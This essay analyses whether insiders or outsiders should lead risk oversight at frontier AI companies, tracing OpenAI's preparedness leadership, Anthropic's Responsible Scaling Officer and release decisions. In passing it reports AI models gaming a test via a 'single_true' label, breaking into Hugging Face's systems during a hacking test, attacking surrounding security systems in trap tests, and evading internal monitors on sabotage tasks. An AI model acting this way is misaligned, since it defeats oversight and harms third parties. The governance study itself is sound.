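# Insiders or outsiders: who should lead risk oversight at frontier AI companies

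## What an AI company's risk leader does, and who counts as an insider

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Some of these models' abilities could do great harm. For example, a model that finds unknown software flaws can help people attack software as well as repair it, and a model that explains laboratory work well may help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The companies therefore each have a risk function, a group that assesses severe risks from the company's models and advises or decides on training, safeguards and release. The group's leader is either an insider, promoted from the company's own staff or founders, or an outsider, who comes from another organisation.

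An insider has familiarity, meaning knowledge of the company's models, tools, people and past decisions that takes time inside to acquire. An outsider is more likely to have independence, meaning freedom from the loyalties, pay, career prospects and reporting lines that discourage unwelcome findings. A newcomer may also bring a fresh look and notice what a predecessor had stopped questioning. Nobody has yet measured how well AI companies oversee risk under insiders compared with outsiders. The existing evidence comes from company boards, security departments, audit firms and banks, which faced a similar choice earlier, and it only partly applies to AI.

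### The rules a risk leader applies

A risk leader works from a safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks usually start from a kind of disaster and work backwards to the capabilities that might cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities that might lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research that speeds up AI itself. It sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice real help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, and OpenAI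 must then have the safeguards in place while still developing it.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since followed, and the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published a template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary developer.

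Still, each company writes its own rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. The February 2026 rewrite dropped language that had implied the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report that one reason for the change was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This matters for the risk leader because whoever makes that declaration is the first to face the incentive.

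### One model, from first tests to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after a month of unusually public deliberation. The procedure in its framework begins well before release, with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI created the group and a Preparedness team in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The group approves the threat models, accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm. Staff then run automated tests on each new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. After reading the report, the group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts.

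OpenAI made its first judgement about Astra within days of the tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had firmer evidence, because Astra had built a complete attack on a hardened browser that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI now considered the model Critical, the first it had placed at that level.

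Test scores alone do not settle such questions, because someone has to choose how to count the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a test of sixty multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63%, well under the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning mark, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a right answer, since a model may refuse a question it could answer, and the score rose to 90%. With refusals counted this way, three of four tests were above their warning marks, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution.

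Someone also has to notice when a test is broken. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff found in the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". Someone who knows the company's tools is better able to catch such a flaw than someone who reads only the final score.

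Next, staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, with evidence that they work. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Some of the work on Astra's safeguards grew out of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Afterwards, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the main run on 28 August. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

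The advisory group sends its recommendation to the CEO or a person the CEO designates, who makes the release decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Some risk remained with Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed the model to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its two announcements and named no person or committee, so it is unclear who weighed these risks.

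Anthropic gives its risk leader a different role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The company also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In-house experts draft it, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and the officer together decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

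Anthropic has an officer sign off, while OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but Anthropic's judgements are no firmer than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, places the model below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but "with some uncertainty". It also raises the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low.

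### Origin, reporting line and the power to stop

Where a risk leader came from, whom they report to, and what they can stop are separate questions, but arguments about insiders and outsiders often treat them as one.

Take OpenAI's advisory group. The CEO or the CEO's delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and appoints the chair, a role that the company expects to rotate. OpenAI explains the terms as a way to keep both continuity of knowledge and fresh perspectives, which is the trade between familiarity and a fresh look in miniature. An outsider who joined the group would arrive with few ties. That person would still owe the seat to the executive whose plans the group judges, and could not hold those plans up, because the leadership can decide without the group. (OpenAI's own word is that the group cannot "filibuster".)

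The outside reviewers whom Anthropic invites to comment on some of its Risk Reports are in nearly the opposite position. They must have no financial interest in the company and no relatives, partners or housemates there, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer can, at least on paper, by withholding approval, though the approval procedure has no rule for what happens when the CEO and the officer disagree. The policy's description of the officer's post includes no comparable test of independence. The strictest tests of independence therefore apply to people who lack the main part of authority, the power to obtain information and to delay or stop a decision.

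Advisory councils are weaker still. A news brief reported that OpenAI planned to create a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners from outside the company would advise it (Coulton, 2025).

### Degrees of outsider

Risk leaders vary in how closely tied they are to the company, with founders at one end of the range. According to Anthropic, its co-founder Sam McCandlish was Responsible Scaling Officer until another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, succeeded him in 2024. A founder knows why the company made its past decisions, having made many of them, and is hard for a chief executive to ignore. But a founder also has more money and reputation at stake in the company than almost anyone else. A promoted researcher has less of both at stake and may have built the tests in question, but owes their career to the colleagues whose model is waiting for release.

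Someone hired from a rival AI company already knows the field, including how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, but has to learn the new company's software, people and history. A hire from banking, aviation or the nuclear industry has to learn all of that and the technical subject too. However, that hire may have long practice in saying no to a powerful boss, which few AI researchers have had reason to develop.

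Outside directors and outside evaluators never join the company's staff. An outside director sits on the board and shares its formal power to overrule the CEO, but depends largely on management for information. An outside evaluator works for another organisation and tests the models or safeguards directly; an embedded evaluator does this with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic ran most of the tests on its September 2026 model itself, and METR's researchers tested the model from outside. Anthropic says such outside input contributes to its launch decisions, but the company still makes those decisions.

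Outsiders who take a job at an AI company soon become insiders. When OpenAI sought a new head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity, according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). The equity gives even an outside hire a stake in the company whose releases they help to judge. Within a year or two, the new hire also has friends on the research teams and past decisions to defend.

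### Noticing, reporting and acting

Accounting has a definition that fits this problem. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An audit therefore fails if the auditor misses the breach or finds it and keeps quiet. Familiarity with the client should mostly raise the chance of discovery, while independence should mostly raise the chance of a report.

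For an AI company the definition needs a third factor. An auditor's opinion reaches investors, who can act on it themselves. A risk leader's warning may reach only the chief executive, who is free to overrule it. So:

*chance that a problem changes a decision = chance of noticing it × chance of reporting it once noticed × chance that the company acts on the report*

The figures below are invented. They show how the factors combine, and nobody has measured them at any AI company.

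| Invented case | Notices | Reports, once noticed | Product | Product with a 30% chance of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Outsider, on arrival | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Outsider who has learned the company and speaks up as before | 70% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.168 |
| Outsider who has learned the company and grown quieter | 70% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.126 |

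An outsider starts out exactly as effective as an insider, noticing fewer problems but being more willing to report them. If the outsider learns to notice 70% of problems and stays just as willing to report them, the outsider becomes much more effective than the insider. If that willingness falls to 60% in the meantime, nearly all of the advantage disappears, and below about 57% the outsider becomes the worse choice.

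The last column matters more than the differences between the rows. With a 30% chance of action, even the best case in the table leads to a changed decision on only about 17 problems in 100. Doubling that chance to 60% would raise the plain insider from 0.12 to 0.24, above the best outsider with a 30% chance. On these numbers, a company would gain more by giving its existing risk leader real authority than by replacing them.

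The arithmetic favors outsiders, though, because it assumes that the company is equally likely to act on a warning from anyone. A chief executive may well act more often on a warning from a trusted colleague of ten years. If the insider's chance of action were 45% and the outsider's stayed at 30%, the insider would score 0.18, higher than every outsider in the table. The factors also affect one another, since a leader who expects no action has less reason to risk goodwill by reporting a problem.

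The formula leaves out false alarms. A risk leader who objected to every release would score perfectly on noticing and reporting, but colleagues would soon stop listening. This omission matters more for AI than for accounting, where records often show whether a breach occurred. Astra's biology score could be 63% or 90%, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals, and a leader who chose the other method would not obviously have missed anything.

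## OpenAI's head of preparedness, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic risks, from its competitor Anthropic. He was the third person to hold the post in just over two years. If where a risk leader comes from makes a large difference, OpenAI's record should show some effect. But it is hard to credit or blame any one holder for what happened, because the company also left the post empty for about ten months and reorganised the work around it at least twice.

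### Three heads and a vacancy

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, was the first head of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in December 2023. In July 2024 the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, ran the team day to day, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025), an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete. Candela had first become a manager in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed, so he too had spent at least part of his career elsewhere.

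Candela stepped down around late March 2025 and joined a team working on healthcare. He called himself an intern there, having written no code for eleven years. The public learned of the move three weeks later, when he announced it on LinkedIn. Obsolete does not report that either man had clashed with management over a model. OpenAI's spokesperson said Candela had worked closely on the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company published the day after his announcement.

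| Head of preparedness | Came from | In post | Length | Next job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | December 2023 to July 2024 | about 7 months | AI reasoning, at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Management career that began before OpenAI existed | July 2024 to late March 2025 | about 8 months | Healthcare team, at OpenAI |
| Nobody | | Late March 2025 to February 2026 | about 10 months | |
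| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | From February 2026 | Unclear after July 2026 | Unclear |

By December 2026, none of the three had served a full year in the post. Their reporting lines are harder to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that OpenAI did not publicly name the executive overseeing this work until August 2026.

Madry seems to have had more influence than his title suggested. OpenAI put him on its board's safety committee when it created the committee in May 2024, and a former senior employee told Obsolete that he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That account comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits what followed. Two months after the committee began, Madry was no longer head of preparedness, and his successor inherited the title without the same influence.

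It went instead to Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. She chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that recommends whether to release a model. By mid-April 2025 she had led it for two months, so she must have started while Candela was still head of preparedness. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had put all safety governance under this group and divided the preparedness work among several teams. The spokesperson also credited Agarwal with "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI therefore had an influential insider but no head of preparedness for most of 2025.

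The framework continued to work to some extent during the vacancy. In June 2025, about three months after the post became empty, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company set out extra safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. OpenAI later cited this as an example of the framework guiding it through a change in capability. April had gone less well. The company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson said such descriptions were not "very fair". Both came within weeks of Candela's exit, which is too soon to blame them on the vacancy.

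### What the advertised job could decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the vacancy on X in late December 2025. He warned applicants that the job would be stressful and they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Rogelberg described the work as covering hacking, dangerous biological abilities and systems that can improve themselves. It also covered users' mental health, which is not one of the three capabilities the framework tracks.

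Rogelberg does not mention a power to delay or stop a model in her account of the listing, nor does Altman in the remarks she quotes. The framework leaves that power with the CEO or a delegate. A head of preparedness could presumably choose tests, judge their results, propose safeguards and argue for caution. It is unclear whether the head would also sit on the advisory group, because the framework does not identify the group's members.

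OpenAI was therefore hiring someone who could make the company more likely to notice a problem and hear about it. Whether anyone would act on the warning still depended mostly on Altman.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, got the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate" and reports that the two planned to make changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time for the work.

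He looked like a good compromise between familiarity and independence. He knew how a frontier company tests its models, and he had no past decisions at OpenAI to defend. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety, so he might also have arrived ready to question some of OpenAI's habits. The chief executive publicly supported him too, which can help more than a written rule in a framework, but only while the chief executive stays interested.

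In February 2026, the month he was hired, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. He probably had little part in that decision.

### Safety moves under research

Johannes Heidecke, an insider, left OpenAI in July 2026. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and become head of safety systems in 2024, after his predecessor, Lilian Weng, resigned. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that his work included the preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities. Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke had told colleagues he was leaving, after a reorganisation that combined safety and research.

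Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). Her title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to a newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (2026). The new structure put the people who assess OpenAI's models under the same executives as the people who build them. Stan pointed out that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

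Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). That month, OpenAI lost both the insider who oversaw its tests for dangerous abilities and the insider who had led its advisory group the year before.

The next change is disputed. On 17 August Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to this account, the company assigned biological risk, hacking and other subjects to separate senior people in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. Constantin objected that no single team had the whole picture any longer.

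OpenAI answered the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but observed that both sides agree each subject has its own leader.

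The two accounts differ mainly on whether several subject leaders under one executive still count as a team, and a company about to sell shares has reason to prefer one answer. It would be more useful to know whether anyone below Jain is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole, which was Scandinaro's job when he arrived. OpenAI's statement names Jain and mentions the subject leaders, but it does not mention Scandinaro or a head of preparedness. He may still have the title and report to Jain, lead one of the subjects, or have moved to other work. It is odd that his role after July is unclear, given how publicly the chief executive had filled the post six months earlier.

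The split matters because some risks fall under more than one subject. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both criminals using the model to attack computer systems and the model attacking them on its own. A hacking specialist can judge how good the model is at breaking in, but people who study alignment have to judge whether it would do so without instructions. Someone has to combine their findings, and under the August arrangement that appears to be Jain, who also runs a safety department.

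### The case for integration

Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that safety had become harder to coordinate than ever. He told Zeff in a statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while the company is still developing it, so a team that first sees a model near its release comes too late. By then the company has also spent most of the money and announced the product, or at least planned around it. People who work alongside the researchers can object earlier, when the model is easier to change.

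The Hugging Face breach also supports the argument, because it happened during an internal test, long before any customer was involved. OpenAI later reran the situation and concluded that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the breach. The company's own research environment lacked those safeguards, so a risk function that concentrated on releases would have missed the gap.

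Afterwards staff turned the hardest tasks from the same hacking test into a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. Building such a test takes people who know exactly how the earlier one went wrong, and they mostly work in or near research.

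The older arrangement had not kept people well informed either. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so closed off that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept its promises, or who was working on them.

However, Chen's argument supports early access more clearly than it supports a shared boss. OpenAI could let safety staff read training records and sit in on planning meetings while reporting to someone else. A defender of the merger might reply that departments without a common boss tend to shut each other out, even when they have formal access. That is plausible, and it would explain why the company has now tried the same thing twice.

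The drawback is that one executive answers for both progress and caution. If a safety leader wants to delay a training run and a research leader does not, Glaese can settle the matter, and if she cannot, Chen can. The decision may well be wise, but the CEO and the board may see only the agreed plan and never learn that anyone disagreed. The advisory group still sends its recommendations directly to the CEO under the framework, but this helps only if the disagreement reaches the group.

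### The halt of August 2026

Within weeks of the reorganisation, OpenAI held back a model because of the company's own threshold for hacking ability. This is the best available evidence on whether a company can stop work when its risk function is part of research. The reports of a halt are correct, but OpenAI stopped only some of its work on the model, and a broader pause in training had a different cause.

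The broader pause came from the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it admitted to "great cost and delays" in frontier research.

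On 7 August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but it also began to monitor the model in every setting where it acted as an agent.

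Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, and suggests that the slowdown might be a first for a frontier company. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement.

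So a merged organisation can stop work because of a suspicion alone, even at considerable cost. This counts in OpenAI's favour, particularly since companies have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

It is much less clear that the risk function stopped anyone, because nothing public suggests that research leaders wanted to carry on. The company had just suffered an embarrassing breach that harmed another firm, and the government was paying attention, so an executive who cared only about research might also have chosen to pause. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The merged structure was only about a month old and applied rules dating from April 2025, so one could just as easily credit the halt to the earlier organisation.

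A proper test would need a case in which a safety leader wanted to stop and a research leader wanted to continue. The closest case is the launch of GPT-5.6 in the week of Heidecke's announcement, which went ahead although OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors. There is no public record of anyone in the risk function opposing the launch, so the case is only weak evidence.

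The August changes did give some staff a power that the head of preparedness never visibly had. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system now alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who want to continue to show that it is safe. It also strengthens the case for integration, since researchers share the duty to stop and know enough to do it quickly.

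The rule works only if staff follow it, and at least one report about that is worrying. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), retells an essay by David Robinson, a member of the safety team who resigned that autumn. According to this account, OpenAI's defences failed again after it had tightened security following the Hugging Face breach. The monitors raised an alarm, but nobody stopped the training run until two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule was already in force, which is unclear, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

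### Robinson's resignation

Robinson published the essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had never been head of preparedness, but probably few people knew the job's rules better. He had led the transparency work on the safety team, overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years.

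Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, until one is too large to learn from. He thought more rules would not help much, because staff were always rushing towards the next launch and rarely had time to consider a major change. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

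He wanted the companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that a person pressing the wrong button would not cause a disaster. He also wanted a new science that could ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it in place before anyone built much stronger systems. He had concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

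The events of the summer partly support each side. After the breach, OpenAI took only weeks to rebuild its research environment, write a new test and train a model that passed it, which is how supporters of trial and error hope it will work. But OpenAI learned this lesson only after a break-in at another company, and by Robinson's account the repaired defences soon failed again. The Astra decision of 7 August fits his description less well, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any harm had occurred.

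The comparison with nuclear power has a weakness that Robinson partly concedes. Engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways they fail, and they design layers of protection around that list. Nobody has such a list for frontier models, which is presumably why he asks for new science as well as old safety habits. Some of those habits do not require a list. A plant operator can shut down a reactor after an alarm without knowing what caused it, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a version of the same practice.

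According to Wallstreetcn, Robinson said that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. Scandinaro was an outsider to OpenAI, but he came from Anthropic, which builds similar models at a similar speed under a similar kind of framework. He could notice where OpenAI did worse than Anthropic, but he was less likely to notice what both companies had failed to question. If Robinson is right about the culture, a hire from a competitor had too similar a background to change it.

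However, an airline safety engineer would have taken longer to become useful, and earlier holders of the job had lasted seven and eight months.

### How little the newcomer's origin explains

OpenAI made three major judgements under its framework after the second version appeared, and it is hard to connect any of them to the head of preparedness. When its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, the post was empty. When it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, Scandinaro was only just arriving. By the time it held back Astra in August, the structure it described had no visible place for him. He may have done important work in between, on tests or safeguards that did not credit him by name. But a reader could not tell where he came from by looking at what the company did.

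Comparing tenures does not help decide between insiders and outsiders either. Heidecke ran safety systems for about two years, far longer than Madry or Candela ran preparedness, which might suggest that insiders last longer and so have more chance to use what they know. But Heidecke had a different job with a larger department, and he and Agarwal both left in the month of the reorganisation. With so few people, and different posts, models and bosses in each case, the difference in tenure could easily be due to chance.

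Robinson's tenure suggests a further reason for caution. If three and a half years makes someone one of the longest-serving employees, most of the staff are fairly new. A promoted insider's advantage in familiarity over a recent hire is then smaller than at a bank or an accounting firm. A good newcomer could close much of that gap in a year or so, though none of OpenAI's heads of preparedness had that long.

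The stronger pattern is that OpenAI could easily change the post. The company reassigned its first head without an announcement, and the second left the role with little public notice. OpenAI then left the job vacant, filled it again with much publicity, and reorganized the work under it within six months. An appointee who expects such changes has less reason to risk losing colleagues' goodwill by giving an unwelcome warning, whether the appointee came from Anthropic or from within OpenAI.

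A more senior insider might have been harder to move, but OpenAI's history gives only limited reason to think so. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find out how to safely build AI systems smarter than humans. According to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites, the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Both men left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

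## Founders in charge of safety policy at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's risk leaders would be much harder to reassign than OpenAI's heads of preparedness. Both known Responsible Scaling Officers are co-founders who held a second senior job. Sam McCandlish was also chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024 according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was also chief science officer.

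There is no sign that Anthropic has appointed anyone since then, and its current policy refers to the officer only by title, so Kaplan probably still has the job. If he does, he has held it for more than two years, about three times as long as either of OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness held theirs.

### What the officer decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists six duties for the officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures the work has enough resources, handles reports of violations, interprets unclear rules, and proposes rule changes.

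The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly judge Anthropic's Risk Reports and propose changes to the policy. Those changes require approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust's members hold no equity in the company.

The officer's formal duties were broader before version 3 took effect in February 2026. The table compares the current policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

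| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer's stated responsibility | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| Extra testing | Officer could order a full assessment of a model | Not a listed duty |
| A model just below a threshold | Officer could limit further training until safeguards were ready | Not a listed duty |
| Notice to the board and the trust | Before the company released the model | After the CEO and the officer approve a Risk Report |

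Kaplan may still be able to order tests or limit training, but he would be doing so as a senior research executive.

The later notice to the board matters more. In 2025, directors could object before a release. Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, so directors may now receive the full reasoning only after customers have started using the model. Another co-founder, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

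### Why a founder might do the job well

Some of the officer's judgements are hard even to understand without a technical background. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. After readers interpreted "doubling" differently, the company explained in April 2026 that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity.

The current policy gives the example of a company that, in a normal year, triples the computing power it uses to train its models and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

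Kaplan and McCandlish are unusually well prepared for this kind of question. Both were lead authors on the 2020 research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. (Kaplan had been a research consultant at OpenAI, according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*.) A risk officer hired from a bank would need someone to explain the calculation, and that person might well work on the model under review.

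A founder may also find it easier to get resources. When Anthropic wrote its plans for protecting more dangerous models from theft, it expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security or closely related work. A recent hire would struggle to move that many people into those roles. Anthropic put the stronger safeguards into effect in May 2025, seven months after Kaplan's appointment. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. This fits the argument for a founder, but an officer with less standing might have managed it too, with a clear rule and a supportive chief executive.

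Founders are also hard to dismiss. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trust will still choose a majority of the directors, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. An officer with this much protection can give an unwelcome warning with little fear for their career, and in this respect a founder may be more independent than a salaried outsider.

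### The same person on both sides

The protection helps less if the officer does not want to give the warning. As chief science officer, Kaplan helps lead the research that he may have to stop as Responsible Scaling Officer. Because he holds both roles, he could settle a conflict between safety and research without speaking to anyone. At OpenAI, such a conflict would involve separate safety and research leaders, though they might settle it before the chief executive hears of it.

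A long delay to a model could also reduce the value of Kaplan's equity just as the company prepares to sell shares, and Amodei has a similar financial interest. Requiring both the CEO and the officer to decide would therefore be a stronger safeguard if one of them had less to lose.

Anthropic's safety policy has come to depend more on judgement. The first version relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of the newly announced version objected that safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan".

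Anthropic had a good reason to move away from fixed tests. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and an old test could miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. But a fixed test gives the same result whoever runs it, so the change made the officer's independence more important.

### Lapses in the first year, and a larger one later

When Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment, it also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year, when McCandlish was the officer.

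- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic ways to bring out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one field, staff had not designed the tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model.

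Someone without technical knowledge could have noticed that the tests were late. Noticing the missing techniques is a better test of familiarity with the technology, because leaving them out can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic's staff found these gaps in their own work and published them, which counts in favour of the insiders.

They also decided how serious the gaps were, and Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. In response to them, the company extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule about the autonomy tasks, replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates and began to track the missing techniques systematically. Most of these changes brought the rules closer to what staff had already done.

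That is not necessarily a bad outcome. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin with confidence. An independent officer might have accepted both arguments, but would have had less reason to find them convincing because they would not have been excusing a close colleague's first year.

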